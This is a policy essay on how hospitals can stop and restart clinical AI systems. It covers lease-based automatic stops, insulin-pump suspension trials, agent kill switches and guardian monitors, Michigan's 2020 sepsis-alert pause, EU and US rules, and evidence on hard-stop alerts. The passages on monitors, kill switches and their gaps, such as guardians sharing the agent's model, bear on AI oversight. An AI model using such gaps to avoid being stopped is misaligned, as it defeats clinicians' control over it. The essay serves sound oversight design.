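The 10-minute lease looks like a reasonable compromise for a sepsis alert. It would be too slow for a device that could harm a patient in four minutes, and such a device should have its own safety system at the bedside. Hospitals can reduce needless stops by keeping the lease server on site, so that an internet failure alone doesn't stop the AI. A fault in the hospital's internal network would still stop it, at a time when staff may also have lost access to phones and records.

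### Insulin pumps that stop themselves

Trials in type 1 diabetes provide good evidence for automatic stopping. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause seizures or unconsciousness, especially at night. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, low glucose that lasts two to four hours may lead to seizures, and a patient in that state is less able to respond to an alarm. The first pumps with a low-glucose stop therefore suspended insulin for up to two hours if the patient did not acknowledge the alarm.

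In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 247 patients to spend three months using an insulin pump with or without an automatic stop. All wore glucose sensors and had had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during an earlier two-week trial period. The pumps with the automatic stop initially halted insulin when the sensor read 70 milligrams per deciliter or less, without asking the patient to confirm.

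Patients with the automatic stop had 1.5 night-time episodes of low glucose a week, 31.8% fewer than the 2.2 in the control group. A measure that combined the depth and length of the episodes fell by 37.5%. Average glucose control over the three months was practically the same in both groups. All four patients who had a severe episode were in the control group, but four cases are too few to be strong evidence. Medtronic, which makes the pumps, funded the trial and took part in the analysis, and patients knew which pump they had.

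Later pumps stop insulin before glucose reaches the limit. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes a 42-night randomized trial of a predictive system. Among adults and adolescents, at least one reading fell below 60 on 21% of nights with the system and 33% without it. But high readings the next morning were more common with the system. In patients older than 14, glucose exceeded 180 after 27% of nights with the system and 21% without it. In those aged 11 to 14, it did so after 42% of nights with the system and 32% without it. The researchers saw no serious adverse events.

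Unlike an emergency stop on a factory machine, the pump's stop doesn't stay on until someone resets it. Insulin delivery resumes after two hours at most, because people with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for long. Bergenstal and colleagues found that when insulin resumed after a full two-hour stop at night, a third of glucose readings were still below 70 mg/dL. Two hours later, 3.9% were below 70 and 26% were above 200. Designers of an automatic stop for any device that delivers treatment similarly need to work out how long the patient can do without it.

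Unlike most clinical AI, the pump has a sensor that directly measures what harms the patient, and doctors roughly agree on what level is dangerous. No sensor measures, for example, whether a note has left out an allergy. Also, the stop in the 2013 trial interrupted a preset flow of insulin rather than an AI's decisions.

### Proposals for hospital AI agents

Several recent proposals would build automatic stops into the AI agents that hospitals are starting to use. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, suggest giving every agent a named owner and an expiration date. Supervisor programs would monitor the agents and could trigger a kill switch, and the hospital would automatically revoke an agent's credentials when it took the agent out of use.

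They tested the design in 12,000 simulated runs of three imaginary hospitals, where it cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. That result depends heavily on their assumptions. They assumed their own system had a 78% to 92% chance of detecting problems, and a more general framework only 25% to 50%. They also assumed the central control system had a 0.5% chance of an outage each month, during which detection became 70% less effective. They say no data from real use exist yet. Their strictest target for revoking credentials after an agent retires or changes its role is 48 hours, which may be fine for routine changes but is far too slow for an emergency.

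*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework for AI agents in any industry, has a much stricter target. In one of its healthcare examples, if an agent tries to open records without consent, the system must halt it within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. The framework also allows milder responses, such as slowing an agent down, pausing it or cutting its access to sensitive data. Independent "guardian agents" monitor the agent, so the hospital does not rely on the agent's own reports. But guardians that run on the same model as the agent may share its mistakes, which is the problem that β describes. Khan and colleagues set out a plan to test the framework with 50 to 100 scenarios but report no results.

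Two other projects come closer to real hospitals. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, used synthetic patient data and a "controlled pilot deployment", and they emphasize shorter documentation time and easier integration as benefits. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers Hyperscribe, an agent that works inside a health record with a limited set of commands. Its developers use clinician feedback and technical monitoring, and test each change in controlled experiments before release. This can make the next version safer, but it doesn't measure how quickly the current one would stop. None of this work tests an automatic emergency stop in a live hospital.

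### Faults that nobody anticipated

Critics of automatic stops point out that a trigger catches only what somebody thought to measure. The sepsis flag that Adam Hart disputed in Nevada was a single alert on one patient, so it would not have tripped a limit on alert volume.

Supporters can reply that a trigger does not need to identify the cause of a fault. A hospital can set an upper limit on the number of sepsis alerts without foreseeing that a change in laboratory units could cause too many. It should also set a lower limit, because a model that has stopped working without anyone noticing produces no alerts. Neither limit helps if the AI produces the usual number of alerts for the wrong patients.

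A hospital can catch some of those faults by testing the AI before each lease renewal. The gateway could send the AI a fictitious patient for whom the correct answer is known, and renew the lease only if the AI's answer is right. To catch the lactate fault, the fictitious blood result would have to pass through the real laboratory feed, because a result entered at the gateway would still be in the old units.

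This method works well for random errors. If an AI scribe omits an allergy from one in 200 notes at random, one test a minute will almost certainly expose the fault within a day. But if it omits allergies only for dialysis patients and the fictitious patient is not on dialysis, the test will pass every time.

Clinicians can catch some of the faults that automatic triggers miss, so the hospital should keep the manual button and let either the button or the triggers stop the system. If the triggers catch 60% of faults and staff independently catch 20%, together they catch 68%. The total could be lower in practice because staff who trust the automatic stop may pay less attention. If staff caught only 5%, the total would be 62%, two percentage points more than the triggers alone.

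Some unanticipated events are not faults. During a severe outbreak of infection, a hospital might receive ten correct sepsis alerts in ten minutes. The limit that stopped the lactate fault in 80 seconds would switch off the alerts when the hospital most needed them, unless somebody had the authority to raise the limit.

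## The case for stops ordered by a named authority

Whoever raises that limit has to judge whether a surge in sepsis alerts comes from sicker patients or a failing model. A nurse can examine the patients on her own ward, but she usually can't see whether other wards have the same problem or whether the laboratory changed something overnight. Supporters of a named authority, such as a chief medical information officer or an AI committee, think someone who can see all of this should order any hospital-wide stop.

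They also point to the number of patients a mistaken stop can affect. Suppose that sepsis alerts bring forward treatment for two patients a day in a hospital with 600 patients. If a nurse mistakenly stops the alerts on one 24-bed ward for 12 hours, about one such mistake in 25 will delay somebody's treatment. Stopping them across the whole hospital for the same 12 hours would delay one treatment on average.

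A hospital-wide stop also takes coordination, because all 25 wards have to start checking vital signs by hand and somebody may have to find extra nurses.

### Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital had to make this judgment at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It used the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 estimating their percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital set its alert threshold at 6, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Even if the scores were accurate, about 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time.

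Once COVID-19 patients began to arrive, nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt "untenable", in the words of Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), Singh and others later measured the increase. They collected the model's scores from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals together.

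| Start of week | Inpatients | Alerts a day | Share of inpatients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of inpatients with an alert rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though hospitals had canceled elective surgery and had 35% fewer inpatients.

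The emptier wards explain part of the rise. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining inpatients. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from additional alerts. Sicker patients or a worsening model could have caused these, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They add that even correct alerts may have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection.

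An automatic limit on the number of alerts would not have tripped at first, because total alerts in the second week after the first case were slightly lower than before the pandemic. A limit on the share of patients with an alert might have tripped in the third week, when that share reached 15%, roughly a week before Michigan's pause. Somebody would still have had to decide whether to turn off a sepsis warning while the hospital was filling with seriously ill people.

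*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, says that the clinical AI committee in Michigan chose to "decommission" the model because of "spurious alerting". Four months later, Wong and colleagues, again including Singh, called the decision a pause and treated a fault in the model as only one possible explanation.

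Neither group reported when the first nurse complained, how long the committee took or whether the alerts ever came back. The interval of three to four weeks includes the roughly two weeks the alerts took to climb noticeably, so the committee may have acted within a day of hearing from the nurses or taken more than a week. The Michigan case is therefore good evidence that a committee will stop an AI based on nurses' reports, but it doesn't show whether committees are fast enough.

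### Faults that begin away from the bedside

Finlayson and colleagues attribute Michigan's trouble to dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because the data it receives no longer match the data its developers used. COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The change of laboratory units in the lactate example is a simpler case of the same problem.

Staff far from the patient are often the first to know about such a change. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy dropped suddenly after the records software was replaced, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers restored the model's accuracy by changing how they fed it the data. A nurse would have had little chance of connecting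 the bad predictions with the software, but the IT department would have known when the software changed.

The US switch to a new set of diagnosis codes, ICD-10, is another example. In insurance claims for more than 18 million adults, one in six diagnostic categories abruptly became over 20% more or less common. A model that relied on the old codes could have gone wrong overnight in every hospital that used it.

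Other shifts are easiest to see at the bedside. Finlayson and colleagues cite a commercial melanoma detector whose specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly identified as harmless, differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. The person who drew the marks is better placed than a committee to notice this problem.

The letter therefore assigns a committee to track changes in software, patients and the model's accuracy, and clinicians to report output that conflicts with their own judgment. It recommends making reporting easy and responding to every clinician who reports a concern. But the reports go to a formal committee review, for which the letter sets no deadline.

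### Stopping as an institution

Perez's legal theory supports this position. He regards a stop button as a device and stopping as something institutions do, which means settling four questions beforehand: what people can stop and at what risk, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. In Michigan, the hospital could pause the alerts, the committee had the authority to do so, and nurses' reports were enough evidence. The nurses' knowledge counted, but as far as the published accounts show, they could only ask for a pause.

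Perez also distinguishes a simple stop, like an escalator's, from a networked one, like a railway's. Halting one train affects the trains behind it, so the railway has to coordinate the stop across the system. Stopping a sepsis alert on one ward is closer to stopping an escalator, but stopping it on 25 wards that share doctors, a laboratory and intensive care beds is closer to stopping a train.

The incident study described earlier gives his theory some support. Nobody stopped the AI in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, and institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organizations halted 76 systems, government bodies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34. Only 32 were automatic technical stops.

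These figures probably understate what automatic stops can do. Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near harm, and people seldom report a stop that worked before anyone noticed a problem. He also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, which raises the share of incidents with no stop.

His finding about authority is more relevant to hospitals. In 632 of the 972 unstopped incidents, no stop existed, though one was possible. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. A hospital could fill the authority gap by naming an official, or just as well by giving every nurse the power to stop the AI. In the remaining 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped the AI but didn't, and giving someone a new title would do little to change that.

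The coding was fairly reliable on some questions and weak on others. The two language models that coded the incidents agreed on what stopped the AI in about 80% of them, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance, then rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The split between missing authority and missing technology is less certain still, because he has no agreement figure for it and his rules counted deepfakes and similar content as gaps in authority. Perez's 80% finding is more secure, since resolving the contested cases the other way would raise it to about 86%.

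### What law and guidance require

European law requires hospitals to put somebody in charge of oversight but lets them choose whom. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must make sure the people overseeing it can stop it. The supplier can build that control into the product or specify measures for the hospital to put in place.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These people could be ward nurses or a single official. If the hospital has reason to think the AI may endanger patients even when staff follow the supplier's instructions, it must tell the supplier or distributor and the regulator "without undue delay" and suspend use.

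Neither article sets a time limit for stopping the AI, though the Act does limit how long a supplier may take to report a serious incident. Perez puts that limit at 15 days, or ten if somebody has died. Perez identifies other gaps. The hospital judges for itself whether the risk is serious enough, using instructions the supplier wrote. Nobody has to confirm that the AI has actually stopped, and the Act does not name anyone who may restart it.

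Hospitals have time to prepare, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that the EU already regulates under the laws listed in Annex I.

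Medical devices fall under the later date. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that the amendments removed only machinery from the high-risk rules. That could still change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical-device rules the main framework for these devices, according to Taylor Wessing.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. AI intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if unmodified, and this may include older systems in some public hospitals. Hospitals probably welcome the extra time, since *The EU AI Act* cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the new duties.

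American hospitals have even less guidance. Perez found no US law written specifically for AI that provides a way to stop a system already in operation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Item MANAGE 2.4 of the framework calls for working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system, but it also sets no time limit.

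The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* recommends a governance committee with real authority that meets often enough to keep pace with AI. Its advice is mainly about which tools to approve, and it too sets no time limit for stopping one.

### How governance slows a stop

Without an outside time limit, how quickly a hospital can stop an AI tool depends on its own routines. A common cause of delay is not knowing who owns the tool. CommonSpirit Health, a US system of 150 hospitals, tracks 260 active AI tools, according to the AHA. If a hospital with that many tools has not recorded who owns each one, a nurse who calls at night may have to try IT, the informatics office and the department that bought the software.

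Customizing a tool can make it even less clear who is responsible for it. Under the EU AI Act, a company or hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal supplier, and the original developer then loses that role even if it still runs the model. Perez warns that this can shift the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

Ordinary support procedures also cause delay. If staff have to report a faulty AI through the IT ticket system, the report waits in the same queue as password resets and printer repairs. The technician who picks it up may not be able to turn off a clinical tool.

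Committees can take much longer, because hospitals set them up to approve purchases. CommonSpirit's committee has 25 members and has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. Intermountain Health aims to decide on an idea within 30 days. That is quick for adopting a new tool, but if a stop request took as long, an AI producing 120 outputs an hour would release 86,400 before the decision.

This table compares hypothetical routes for the same AI. The committee rows assume that a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between meetings.

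| Who must approve the stop | Assumed wait | Outputs released |
|---|---|---|
| One on-call person | 5 minutes | 10 |
| IT staff working through tickets | 4 hours | 480 |
| A committee that meets weekly | 3.5 days | 10,080 |
| A committee that meets every 30 days | 15 days | 43,200 |

Committees can call emergency meetings, and Michigan's may have done so. But someone has to recognize that the problem justifies a meeting and then reach enough members, which is hardest at night.

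A hospital with a quick decision-maker may still be unable to stop an AI that only the vendor can turn off. Perez observes that hospitals tend to encounter AI failures before the vendor does but can't inspect the model, so they depend on the vendor's account. Airlines also buy complicated machines from other companies, but they keep engineers who can challenge the manufacturer. An AI agent's model usually runs on someone else's servers, and the hospital controls only the connection to its own records. The hospital should make sure it can cut that connection without the vendor's help.

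### Authority delegated in advance

Supporters of a named authority can answer most of these complaints by keeping the committee out of decisions made during an emergency. The committee decides beforehand which systems can be stopped, how widely and on what evidence. It then gives one on-call person the power to stop an AI across the hospital without consulting anyone, and reviews the decision afterwards.

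The written delegation should be specific. For a sepsis alert, it might allow the on-call person to order a hospital-wide stop after similar complaints from two wards, or after one complaint that they can confirm from hospital data. That person also needs a working switch so that they don't have to phone someone else to stop the alert.

In the lactate example, the nurse stops the alerts on her ward at 2:10 a.m. Suppose pressing the stop also pages an on-call AI officer. At 2:13 the officer opens a dashboard and sees that the other 24 wards are receiving alerts at the same unusual rate. The laboratory confirms that it has just changed its units, and at 2:16 the officer stops the software everywhere. The other wards receive about 43 alerts between 2:10 and 2:16.

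The automatic limit in the previous section would have acted sooner, but it would also have switched off correct alerts during an outbreak. The officer could have seen that the laboratory results were sound and the patients were ill, and left the alerts on.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the named authority may not answer a page. If she misses one page in ten, and a backup independently misses one in ten, both will miss one in a hundred. The hospital could give each of them five minutes to answer and then let the stop take effect automatically. The wait would be at most ten minutes, during which an AI producing 120 outputs an hour would release 20. The drawback is that the AI would occasionally be stopped across the whole hospital without anyone having checked whether it should be.

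Even ten minutes is too long for a device that could harm a patient in four minutes. The officer's power also would not be a good reason to take the ward button away from the nurse, because her press protected her own patients while the officer was still looking at the dashboard. The case for a named authority is strongest for wide stops of software that advises clinicians, where a few minutes matter less and a mistake affects hundreds of people.

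The on-call person also has to start the fallback. A prepared message to every charge nurse could announce the stop and list the checks staff should begin. Perez would go further and legally require hospitals to maintain a minimum level of essential service, such as triage, whenever an AI system is interrupted.

### Deciding to restart

Restarting a system should be a separate decision, based on stronger evidence than stopping it requires. A person can reasonably stop a sepsis alert on suspicion, because waiting for proof exposes more patients to a possible fault. Once the alert is off, and provided the fallback is working, the hospital has more time to find out what went wrong. The committee is better suited to deciding on a restart than to handling the emergency, and it should hear from the wards that reported the fault.

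The information the committee needs depends on the cause. If the laboratory changed its units, IT can correct the conversion and check it the same night. If the patients have changed, as they did in 2020, the developers may have to retrain the model, and the hospital may need new procedures for responding to its alerts.

The hospital can then run the AI silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, while reviewers compare it with the patients' records. Finlayson and colleagues suggest silent running before a hospital introduces a model in a new clinical setting, and it would work equally well before a restart. Reviewers can use a statistical rule of thumb to decide how long to continue. If they find no errors in *n* independent outputs, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*.

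To show that the error rate is below 1%, reviewers need 300 outputs without an error. An AI producing 120 outputs an hour would generate that many in two and a half hours, and staff would need five hours to check them at one minute each. These times apply to outputs that a reviewer can check immediately, such as a note or a unit conversion. Checking a sepsis prediction takes longer because reviewers must wait to see whether the patient becomes ill.

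Once the output looks sound, the hospital can restart the AI on one ward before the others, much as Anthropic restored access in stages after withdrawing two of its models in June 2026. The committee should also set a date for deciding whether to restart at all. Otherwise, a temporary stop can become permanent without anyone choosing to make it so, and the ward may rely on an emergency fallback for months.

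## Do confirmation steps protect patients or delay them?

A hospital that tests an AI silently before restarting it adds friction on purpose. Friction is any step between deciding to do something and doing it, such as a confirmation box, a login or a call for approval. Supporters argue that without these steps, a tired clinician will click past an important warning or switch off a working system by mistake. Opponents reply that the same steps delay clinicians who are right, sometimes when minutes matter.

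Most of the evidence on confirmation steps comes from drug prescribing, where hospitals have long experimented with how hard it should be to ignore an alert. These steps restrain the clinician, so the results apply only indirectly to a button that restrains the AI.

### The Philadelphia trial

Patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some went on prescribing the combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of a stricter measure, in which the ordering software blocked orders for the combination and opened a window explaining why. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians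 could still get around it.

The trial included 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians. Half got the new alert, and the other half continued to get the pharmacists' phone calls. The researchers counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when a control clinician would have triggered one. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined.

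The trial began in August 2006. The university's ethics board ended it early, in February 2007, because four patients in the alert group had not received a drug they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The board had originally questioned whether the trial was ethical for the control group, because it was so sure the alert would work.

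Clinicians could get past the block by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They did so for only seven alerts. Otherwise they had to phone the pharmacy. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, called the method of getting past such a block "deliberately inconvenient".

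A phone call takes minutes, so it can't by itself explain delays of one to three days. Strom and Schinnar do not give a cause for any of the four delays, but the wording of the alert may be one. It called the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the clinician should call the pharmacy. For a clinician ordering warfarin, the only instruction was to discontinue the antibiotic. A resident whose patient needed both drugs could easily have concluded that the hospital did not allow the combination and not pursued the order.

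The trial's measure of success would have hidden this problem, because a clinician who gave up on a necessary drug counted as a success. It may also have understated the benefit of the pharmacists' calls, since prescription changes made after 15 minutes did not count.

Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed the four patients. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine's news release says that none of the four were harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The records are better evidence than a remark to a reporter. They show that the alert delayed necessary treatment, but not that anyone was injured as a result.

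It is also unclear whether the alert did more good than harm. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have held back after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the block probably changed about 85 responses. The four delays occurred among 52 patients, or one in 13. Weighing the benefit against the delays would require knowing how many bleeds the alert prevented, and the researchers had not reviewed the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) reports that the hospitals abandoned the alert and kept the pharmacists' calls. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reason.

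### Hard stops and softer alerts

Hard stops often achieve their designers' aims. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles about them, and most of the studies found improvements in care. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that hard stops did better in three of the four studies that compared them with soft stops, which let a clinician continue after acknowledging the alert. None of the studies compared patients' rates of adverse events under the two designs.

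Milder confirmation steps may have little effect. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert but could then continue. AHRQ's evidence review, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, reports that this kind of soft stop was not effective. A stronger step for warfarin did change prescribing, but it also delayed treatment.

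Hard stops seem to work best when the action can wait, but some patients can't wait three days for an antibiotic. Chemotherapy can reactivate hepatitis B, and AHRQ describes a hard stop that required clinicians to screen patients for the virus before treatment. With the hard stop, clinicians screened 99.3% of patients, compared with 40.2% without it, and fewer patients had severe flare-ups of liver disease. Most patients can also do without a duplicate blood test. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital where doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They made the call after only 3% of alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone.

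Clinicians also work around steps they dislike. Three of the ten studies of user experience in the Powers review found poor acceptance. In one, clinicians avoided a note template because it contained a hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected that clinicians entered false data to avoid triggering an alert. In the third, doctors rushed through a compulsory pain assessment and left contradictory records. A nurse who has to complete a form before stopping a faulty AI might also enter whatever gets her through it fastest.

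Studies of computerized prescribing alerts in general mostly find that they improve prescribing, but there is less evidence that they improve patients' health. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Randomized trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies with weaker designs (50 of 56). Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement. The eight successful randomized trials include the one in Philadelphia, which the ethics board stopped for safety reasons, so an alert can improve prescribing by the researchers' own measure and still be unsafe.

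AHRQ finds moderate-strength evidence that such systems reduce medication errors and low-strength evidence that they reduce injuries from drugs. It considers the net benefit hard to estimate because researchers have generally measured benefits and harms in separate studies.

### Why a high override rate proves little

Hospitals often respond to a high override rate by making alerts harder to dismiss, although many overrides may be justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts on average. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate.

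In one of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of alerts about drug allergies and 78% of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would make both alerts equally hard to override, which for allergies would mostly hinder appropriate decisions.

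Some overrides put patients at risk. In the Poly review, all five studies that looked at injuries from drugs found more of them after inappropriate overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged that 158 of 496 primary care overrides of drug-interaction alerts (32%) were inappropriate. The most common danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure.

These judgments depend on who makes them. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed with one another, but each research team wrote its own criteria. Across studies, the share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Definitions of an override also vary. Many physicians who first appeared to accept an alert later prescribed the same thing again, so *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts an alert as overridden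 if the patient gets the identical prescription within 48 hours, whereas the Philadelphia trial used a window of only ten minutes.

Doctors in a South Korean emergency department overrode a smaller share of medication alerts when patients were sicker. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined 102,887 alerts, which appeared as a line of text that did not interrupt the order. Physicians overrode 63.8% of them overall, 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the type of alert and other factors. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than residents. The study did not assess whether the overrides were right.

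### What a confirmation step costs

A simple confirmation takes only seconds. In a test at five New York emergency departments, prescribers had to confirm the patient's identity in a box that they could not close for 2.5 seconds. According to NEJM Journal Watch, orders for the wrong patient fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Preventing one error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, spread over about 1,670 orders, or about three seconds per order.

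Other steps take longer. In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, re-entering a patient's identifying details added 6.2 seconds to each ordering session, or 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians spent an average of 53 seconds per visit completing an alert about smoking. Postponing it took almost as long, at 52 seconds.

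A confirmation box before an emergency stop adds a short delay, but the bigger risk is that a nurse may be called away with the box still open, and the AI will keep running. Suppose the AI produces 120 outputs an hour. A five-second confirmation would let through an average of one extra output in every six stops. If the nurse is called away in one justified stop out of 50, and an hour passes before somebody else stops the AI, that adds an average of 2.4 outputs per stop, about 14 times as many.

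Confirmation boxes are also better at catching slips than errors of judgment. A doctor who has opened the wrong chart may notice an unfamiliar name in the box, but a nurse who wrongly believes the AI is faulty will confirm that she wants to stop it. It may be possible to prevent slips without a box. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders and reports significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the chart. The photographs took no extra time. A stop button labeled with the name of the ward might prevent some slips in the same way.

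However, information that doesn't interrupt anyone is easy to miss. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, 7 of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice an alert that left them free to keep working.

*The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, a review of 83 studies by Born, Schwarz and colleagues, provides the closest evidence on urgent care. Eighteen of the studies tested automatic alerts early in a visit, when physicians are dealing with threats to life and have not yet made a diagnosis. Only six of those reported positive effects. Of 28 studies of alerts that questioned an order for a scan or a drug later in the visit, 27 found a benefit. The early alerts that improved adherence to guidelines called for a single action, such as a lactate test, while those that did not improve it called for several.

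Born and colleagues think physicians are unresponsive to alerts early on because they already have too much information to deal with. If so, a confirmation box would get the least attention when somebody most needed to stop the AI. But these alerts were about diagnosis and treatment. None of the studies discussed here tests a confirmation step during resuscitation or on an emergency stop for AI.

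### Matching friction to the action

Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. Clinicians accepted hard stops for critical dangers and wanted gentler alerts for everything else. However, the danger of the mistake can't be the only factor in deciding when to use a hard stop, because the Philadelphia alert also concerned a critical danger.

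The comparison from the case for a bedside stop can be extended to include people who give up. As before, *p* is the chance that an action is right, *c* is the harm from a wrong one, *h* is the harm per minute of delay and *d* is the delay in minutes. Let *e* be the share of wrong actions that the extra step prevents, *a* the share of right actions that people abandon because of it, and *H* the additional harm when they do. The step helps on average when

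(1 − p) × e × c > p × (h × d + a × H)

Dismissing a warning, stopping an AI and restarting it give very different values for these quantities.

| Action | Harm if the action is wrong | Harm if a right action is delayed | Suitable friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing one warning | One patient loses one protection | That patient waits for treatment | Little for most warnings, and a block for the few that are almost never wrong |
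| Stopping the AI on one ward | 24 patients temporarily lose a working AI | Faulty output continues on the ward | None before the stop |
| Stopping the AI across the hospital | 600 patients temporarily lose a working AI | Faulty output continues on 25 wards | A quick decision by one on-call person |
| Restarting the AI | A faulty AI reaches patients again | Patients stay on the fallback | A test of the output and a separate decision |

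The evidence is strongest for the first row. The hepatitis B hard stop worked because waiting for a test was likely to harm few patients, so *h* was small. In Philadelphia, some patients needed the drug urgently, and some clinicians apparently gave up. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. In that case *p* is close to zero, and blocking the order does almost no harm.

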